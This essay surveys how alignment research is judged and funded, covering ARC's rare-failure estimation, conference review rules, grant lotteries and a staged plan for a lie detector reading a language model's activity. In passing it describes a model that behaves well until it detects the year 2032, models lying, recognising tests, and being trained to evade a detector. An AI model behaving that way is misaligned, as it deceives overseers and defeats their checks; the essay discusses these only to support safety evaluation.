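ARC later worked on heuristic arguments, which are ways of estimating a quantity from its structure without a full proof. It wants to use them to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Ordinary testing is poor at this when failures are rare. Hilton (2025, *Low probability estimation*) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who try random inputs today might never see it misbehave.

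Looking at how the system works could help testers estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ random trials to see it happen. If they knew about the three failures, they could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

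For years ARC had no clear way to tell whether its estimation methods were good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the standard it adopted, the "matching sampling principle". The baseline is to run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time when given a short explanation of the network's structure. The estimator has to work "mechanistically", which means roughly that it never assumes unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined.

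ARC's first version of this principle had a loophole, since the explanation could simply state the right answer. The revised version therefore gives the network a second input, c, which acts as a randomly chosen question. An explanation is too short to list the answers to all the questions, so it has to be useful for working them out. The requirement is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

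where θ is the network's weights and x is an ordinary random input. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling.

ARC began with small problems, such as estimating how much of a high-dimensional sphere satisfies a set of random constraints, then moved on to simple neural networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it. The method tracks statistics such as means and correlations from layer to layer. For networks of width n and fixed depth, it reduces the time needed to reach an error of ε from the order of n²/ε² to n/ε², when ε is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate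 probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples.

The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but ARC says it found the details that made it work this well only after setting out to beat sampling. That is good evidence that a concrete standard can help a theoretical agenda, though it comes from the people who chose the standard. The method still often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because ARC has not tried to optimise it for the hardware. More seriously, it relies on the weights being random, whereas dangerous behaviour would come from what a network learns in training.

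People outside ARC can now work on its problems. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) suggests a kind of random network for testing a related conjecture about the limits of interpretability. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Many of the better entries remained secret, whereas DARPA had required teams in its speech contests to share their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that beat his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

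### Telling slow progress from none

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks much theoretical work avoids this kind of test. He has complained that alignment theorising often "protects itself from falsification" with words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" (work meant to make a muddled question clear enough to study). He also doubts it is a coincidence that many of the field's central ideas make no testable predictions until AI systems have begun to improve very rapidly.

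The best reply is that researchers sometimes have to find a definition before they can predict anything, and that proposed definitions can fail. The 2013 account of logical uncertainty failed because no computer could approximate it, and ARC's first statement of its principle failed because it had a loophole. "Logical Induction" showed that one algorithm could have many properties that people had only listed before. The field also has the agreed set of problems that Dovetail describes, so critics can measure the field against those.

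This answers the charge that nothing could count against theoretical work. It doesn't show that the work will help with real AI systems, and it doesn't excuse researchers who never state a claim precisely enough to be refuted. Researchers can also keep replacing one failed definition with another for a very long time.

Over a few years, though, slow progress should look different from no progress. One sign of progress is that the solved problems get closer to the real one. ARC has moved from random constraints to random networks, and has partial results for networks in which one layer is trained. If it can handle small trained networks a few years from now, that would be strong evidence of progress. Many new results about random networks and none about trained ones would suggest that ARC had found an interesting branch of mathematics that was not leading to safer AI.

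Researchers can also say in advance what their theory should explain next. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself does this for the next stage of the agenda, which is to identify the structure that training adds to a network and use it to improve the estimates. He says ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has a plan to detect when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, but he says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that it is mostly on hold.

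With Christiano's method, the reasons proposals fail can help show whether researchers are making progress. If new proposals fail for new reasons, researchers are probably learning something. If every proposal fails for the same reason for years, they should be able to make that reason more precise or turn it into a proof that some class of methods can't work, and if they can do neither, they are probably stuck.

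Another sign is that other people need the results. Logical induction was still on a conference programme ten years later, but that is weak evidence, because a small field may return to its best result for lack of a better one. Using it to solve a different problem that had resisted other approaches would be stronger evidence.

### When computers can check the proofs

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a proof passes, people can trust that it is correct without reading it line by line.

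This kind of checking would have solved one of Open Philanthropy's problems in 2016, when it struggled to find even one suitable outside reviewer for the most technical paper. But its advisors mainly doubted that the results were important, and a proof checker can't settle that. It confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, even if those definitions leave out whatever makes real AI systems dangerous. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen similarly distinguishes "epistemic rigor", which includes mathematical proof, from "conceptual rigor", which includes being clear about what the terms mean.

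When proofs are easy to produce, it is also harder to judge researchers by the difficulty of their mathematics. Open Philanthropy got a rough idea of MIRI's productivity by comparing its output with a graduate student's. That comparison would be much less informative if an AI system could produce the same number of theorems in a week. A group could then publish hundreds of correct results about a convenient definition without getting any closer to a useful one.

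On the other hand, AI could weaken MIRI's reason for giving up on agent foundations, which was that the work would take too long. One person who had considered opposing the decision argued that this research should be ready for a period when AI systems can speed it up. A contestant in ARC's contest reported that language models had done almost all the work on his entry, and published a list of 69 ideas that had been tried and rejected. With that kind of help, theorists could check a new definition against dozens of small cases on the day they thought of it. They would still have to decide whether a definition that passed described the AI systems they were worried about.

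## Matching the standard to the stage of the research

Researchers, funders and conferences have tried several ways to give a young idea time without supporting it forever. Most of their rules reduce the risk of stopping good work but increase the risk of continuing bad work, or the reverse. People can also learn to get around these rules.

### Time limits for exploratory projects

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to proxy tasks after a disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders. It distinguishes focused projects, where researchers choose a goal and a proxy task before they start, from exploratory ones, where they follow their curiosity within limits.

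Researchers should start in a realistic setting, one that resembles future AI systems in important ways. The team is wary of toy models, very small language models and models deliberately trained to misbehave, because researchers can easily end up explaining a quirk that capable models don't share. Researchers should also set a time limit in advance. The team aims to get a good signal within two weeks and to drop a direction that shows no promise. Researchers don't have to think about proxy tasks until the time is up, but then they should try to show that their findings help with one, which they may choose at that point. If they can't find a suitable task, they may have one extension, with its own time limit.

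These rules make researchers less likely to continue with a direction for too long, a mistake the team thinks many researchers make. The rules can also lead researchers to drop good ideas, especially ones that are slow to show signs of working. Suppose one direction in ten is promising, and a promising one has a 40% chance of showing a clear sign in any two-week period. In half a year, a researcher who allows two weeks for each direction can try 13 and will recognise about 0.5 promising ones on average. A researcher who allows four weeks can try only six or seven and will recognise about 0.4, so it is better to move on quickly. But if a promising direction has only a 5% chance of showing a sign in the first two weeks and a 40% chance in the next two, the first researcher will recognise fewer than 0.1 on average and the second nearly 0.3.

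DeepMind's team accepts that some work, such as developing new network designs, needs longer than two weeks. It also lets researchers try another approach to the same problem after the first one fails. Theory often needs longer also, as ARC's years of work on random networks suggest.

The easiest way to get around these rules is to wait until the end and pick a task that makes the finding look useful. If a useless finding has a 10% chance of looking helpful on any one task, a researcher who tries ten independent tasks has a 65% chance of at least one apparent success. Repeating the test on fresh data, or on a second task that a colleague picks, removes most of this advantage.

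Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. It might start from a question such as what a model's "Assistant" character is, then try whatever techniques seem useful until it finds an answer. DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful and thinks it can justify looser limits, but doubts many other researchers can. This seems a reasonable exception for people with a good record, though a new group would have to work under the stricter rules first.

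The final check should also depend on whether a project offers a new method or an explanation. DeepMind's team expects researchers to compare a new method with baselines, while researchers with an explanation can test a non-obvious prediction it makes. Someone whose method loses to the baselines may be tempted to present it as an explanation instead, which is fine only if the prediction holds.

### Scoring papers in several ways

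Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences score papers under several schemes at once and accept the best from each. Suppose one paper gets 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for performance, while another gets 7 for both. A conference that ranked papers by their average score would favor the second, even though the first is more novel. If it also ranked papers by novelty alone, it could accept both kinds. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already does part of this by judging papers on correctness and significance, without requiring novelty or better benchmark scores.

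Lotfi and colleagues also want conferences to treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of an important new idea. But reviewers also disagree when one of them has read the paper carelessly, so disagreement is a better reason to review a paper again than to accept it.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, adopted something close to parallel scoring in 2026. Authors in its main track choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each. Under the guidelines, reviewers should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments. Another type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for ideas with "scope beyond what can be validated in a single paper". These ideas must be highly original and potentially very important, and authors must still support their claims strongly.

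NeurIPS (2026) gives a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for neural networks, as an example. The researchers reported promising results on variations of a simple handwriting dataset and did not try to explore everything the design could do. Capsule networks have not displaced the established designs, but that does not show that the conference was wrong to publish the idea.

This system should lead reviewers to reject fewer good ideas for lack of a complete evaluation. Authors could abuse it by calling an unfinished paper a bold concept, so NeurIPS doesn't let anyone change a paper's type after submission and rejects papers submitted under more than one type. Reviewers still have to decide whether an unfamiliar idea is important, a judgment they make less reliably than any other.

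NeurIPS also has a type for negative results. Its guidelines require a result that contradicts a popular belief and an analysis that goes beyond reporting that an experiment failed. The first debate experiments with human readers might not have met this standard. Unsurprising failures may matter as much as surprising ones to a funder deciding whether to continue an agenda, so researchers need somewhere else to report them.

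ICML, another leading conference, asks its 2026 reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, and says that a paper with a high-impact idea "must still meet the same bar for technical soundness". This protects readers from false claims without requiring every idea to be fully developed. But the same instructions list "weak evaluation" as a reason to reject a paper, and reviewers can easily apply that phrase to a sound paper about a rough idea.

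A separate venue can still be strict. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field and can draw on reasoning or a synthesis of earlier work as well as experiments. In the track's first year, the organisers accepted only 40 of the 496 papers they fully considered, or about 8%, which NeurIPS (2025) acknowledged was a lower rate than in other tracks. Such a track may also attract large numbers of plausible arguments that take almost no effort to write. In NeurIPS (2026), the organisers explain that they required position papers to be substantially human-written because AI-written ones posed an acute risk to peer review.

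### Lotteries and support with an end date

Critics worry that protected venues and funding shelter unproductive work. Lotfi and colleagues accept that some projects will fail, but say protected work must still be excellent by some standard, such as rigour or conceptual clarity. They propose "time-limited runway and ex-post tracking, not permanent shelter".

An end date limits how much a funder can lose on a bad choice, but the funder still has to decide what to do when the date arrives. A group that has found nothing could rename its agenda and apply again, or promise only results it has nearly obtained. Comparing the group's earlier predictions with its results would help the funder catch either tactic.

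Lotfi and colleagues suggest a partial lottery for proposals that reviewers can't reliably tell apart. Reviewers remove the proposals below a quality threshold, and the funder draws winners from the rest. Busy reviewers often rely on the same shortcuts, such as looking for good benchmark results, so the same kind of proposal can lose every time. A lottery gives such proposals a chance, but it discards what reviewers know about the proposals above the threshold. Even a weak test can do better than choosing at random, so a lottery makes most sense among proposals that the funder has no informative way to rank.

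#### The British Academy's lottery

Since 2022 the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery to award grants of up to £10,000. Simon Swain, in *The British Academy is trialling a new fairer method*, says these grants were a fitting place to start because they are designed for innovative ideas and pilot studies. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70%, and more than 1,100 applied in the most recent round it covers. About 60% passed the quality threshold in each round.

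Before the change, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and received 11% of awards. Afterwards they submitted 19% and received 17%. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so most of the increase in their share of awards seems to come from who applied rather than from how their applications fared. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) adds that, according to the Academy's chief executive, rejected applicants have been more accepting of the outcome.

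Nobody knows yet whether the lottery led to better research. The grants last up to two years, so the original three-year trial was too short to find out, and the British Academy has extended it to 2028. Chance alone decides which applicants above the threshold get money, so comparing the later work of those who did and didn't could eventually show what the grants achieved. An ordinary gate can't provide this evidence. To learn how many good ideas the threshold rejects, the Academy would also have to fund a few applications that fail it.

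An applicant can improve their chances in a funding lottery by entering several adequate proposals instead of one excellent one, unless the funder limits entries.

#### A staged programme that stopped

Funders can also release money in stages and decide again at each one. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did this in a programme to develop AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then offered one organisation £18 million to take on the whole research agenda for that part of the programme.

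ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple says he had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to produce. ARIA chose instead to expand the programme's mathematical toolkit.

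The work had become less valuable even though the teams had not failed a test, and a funder who checked only milestones would have missed that. By dividing the programme into stages, ARIA avoided committing the £18 million, although the teams had worked for months on their proposals. The decision depended on a few people's forecast of AI progress, which has held up well so far for at least one relevant ability, writing proofs that a computer can check.

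### What alignment funders ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners launched the Alignment Project in 2025. They awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but said they were unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria. A proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team should be likely to deliver. The proposal should "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work" but also have clear objectives, a method, expected outcomes and "clear, tangible outputs". A researcher with a bold idea for an experiment could meet all of these requirements, but one in agent foundations who is still looking for the right definition would find it harder to say what the output will be.

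Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert before a separate panel judged them, which gave them some of the benefits of a design critique. AISI normally pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work and reported on their milestones. This limits the loss if a project stalls, but it encourages applicants to choose milestones they are sure to reach.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Its choices affect much of the field because its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In the request, the funder listed 21 research areas and warned of a "high bar" in three of them: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI,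 and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

These are some of the least mature areas on the list, so the funder was strictest where researchers would find ordinary evidence hardest to produce. That may be sensible if most such proposals are bad, but it makes the funder more likely to reject a good one. Open Philanthropy thought it quite possible that no current approach would be enough to align superintelligent systems. It also said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

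It was more lenient in other ways. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the funder urged them to have a "low bar" for sending one. Larger grants required more discussion, so applicants had to provide more evidence to get more money. Researchers proposing a new language-model design didn't have to compete with the best existing models, but they had to aim for at least the level of Pythia, a family of modest research models. This standard suits an immature method because it excludes toy models without requiring a new design to beat models that companies have spent years improving.

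### One detector through three stages

Suppose a group wants to detect lies by reading a language model's internal activity. The group might use the following standards, though the right time limits would depend on the work.

| Stage | Evidence required | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, for two to four weeks | A correct prediction about how a capable model's activity differs when it lies, tested on conversations that the group has not yet examined | No successful prediction by the end of one extension |
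| Comparison with baselines, for about six months | The detector catches lies that the best simple methods miss, including unfamiliar kinds of lie | The detector adds nothing useful to those methods, and more data no longer improves it |
| Reliance in deployment | The failure rate is low enough for a particular use, and outsiders have tried hard to defeat the detector | Someone finds a way around it, or the company changes the model without repeating the tests |

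During exploration, it is acceptable for the detector to perform worse than every baseline, because the group is still trying to learn whether the model's activity differs between lies and honest mistakes. If the group finds no sign of a difference in the time allotted, it should drop the approach, though another way of studying the question may still be worth trying.

In the second stage, the group should measure what the detector adds as well as how it ranks. Suppose a simple method, in which another model reads the conversation, catches 800 of 1,000 test lies, and the new detector catches 700. If those 700 include 100 of the 200 that the simple method missed, the two together catch 900. The detector could then be useful even though it ranks second, as long as using both doesn't cause too many false alarms. Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in much the same way.

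A good result at this stage may still be far too weak for deployment. Suppose the two methods together catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers. If the model lies once in every 10,000 answers, then in a million answers the company will catch 90 of the 100 lies and get about 10,000 false alarms. These flags could help staff choose which conversations to review, but they would be a poor basis for shutting the model down automatically.

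To claim that the detector misses fewer than one lie in 1,000, the company needs much more evidence. Even if the detector missed none, testers would need about 3,000 independent test lies to be 95% confident in that claim. Those lies would also have to resemble the ones the model tells outside tests, which is difficult to ensure if the model can recognise a test. Outsiders should therefore try to build cases that evade the detector, including by training a model to do so. If they succeed, the company should stop relying on the detector, though the group can return to the second stage and try to fix it.

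### Lenient funding and strict safety claims

A funder can support this detector while a company refuses to rely on it, even if both agree on how likely it is to work. If success would be worth 20 times what the research costs, the funder can justify paying for it when the chance of success is above 5%. Now suppose the company gains 1 unit from relying on a detector that works and loses 10 from relying on one that doesn't. It should rely on the detector only if the chance that the detector works is above about 91%. At 30%, the research should continue, but the company should not use the detector to justify releasing a model.

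Strict rules for safety claims also make it less risky to fund unusual ideas. If nobody relies on a method before it has passed much harder tests, a bad grant mostly wastes money and researchers' time. Early work still has to be honest and sound, as ICML requires, but researchers can make smaller claims. Claiming that a pattern predicts some lies requires less evidence than claiming that a detector makes a model safe to release.

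The risk is that a company will cite a paper that supports only the first claim as proof of the second. Lotfi and colleagues warn that regulators are starting to write benchmarks into AI rules, which are much harder to revise than a conference's habits. A regulator should ask for evidence about the particular model and use, even if researchers already have a popular test.

A very strict standard could leave a helpful detector unused for years. The company can avoid this by running the detector as an extra alarm without weakening any other safeguard. The company will then catch some lies it would otherwise have missed, and it can learn how the detector fails from lies that only other methods catch. But until the detector meets the stricter standard, the company can't use a lack of alarms as a reason to release a model it would otherwise hold back.
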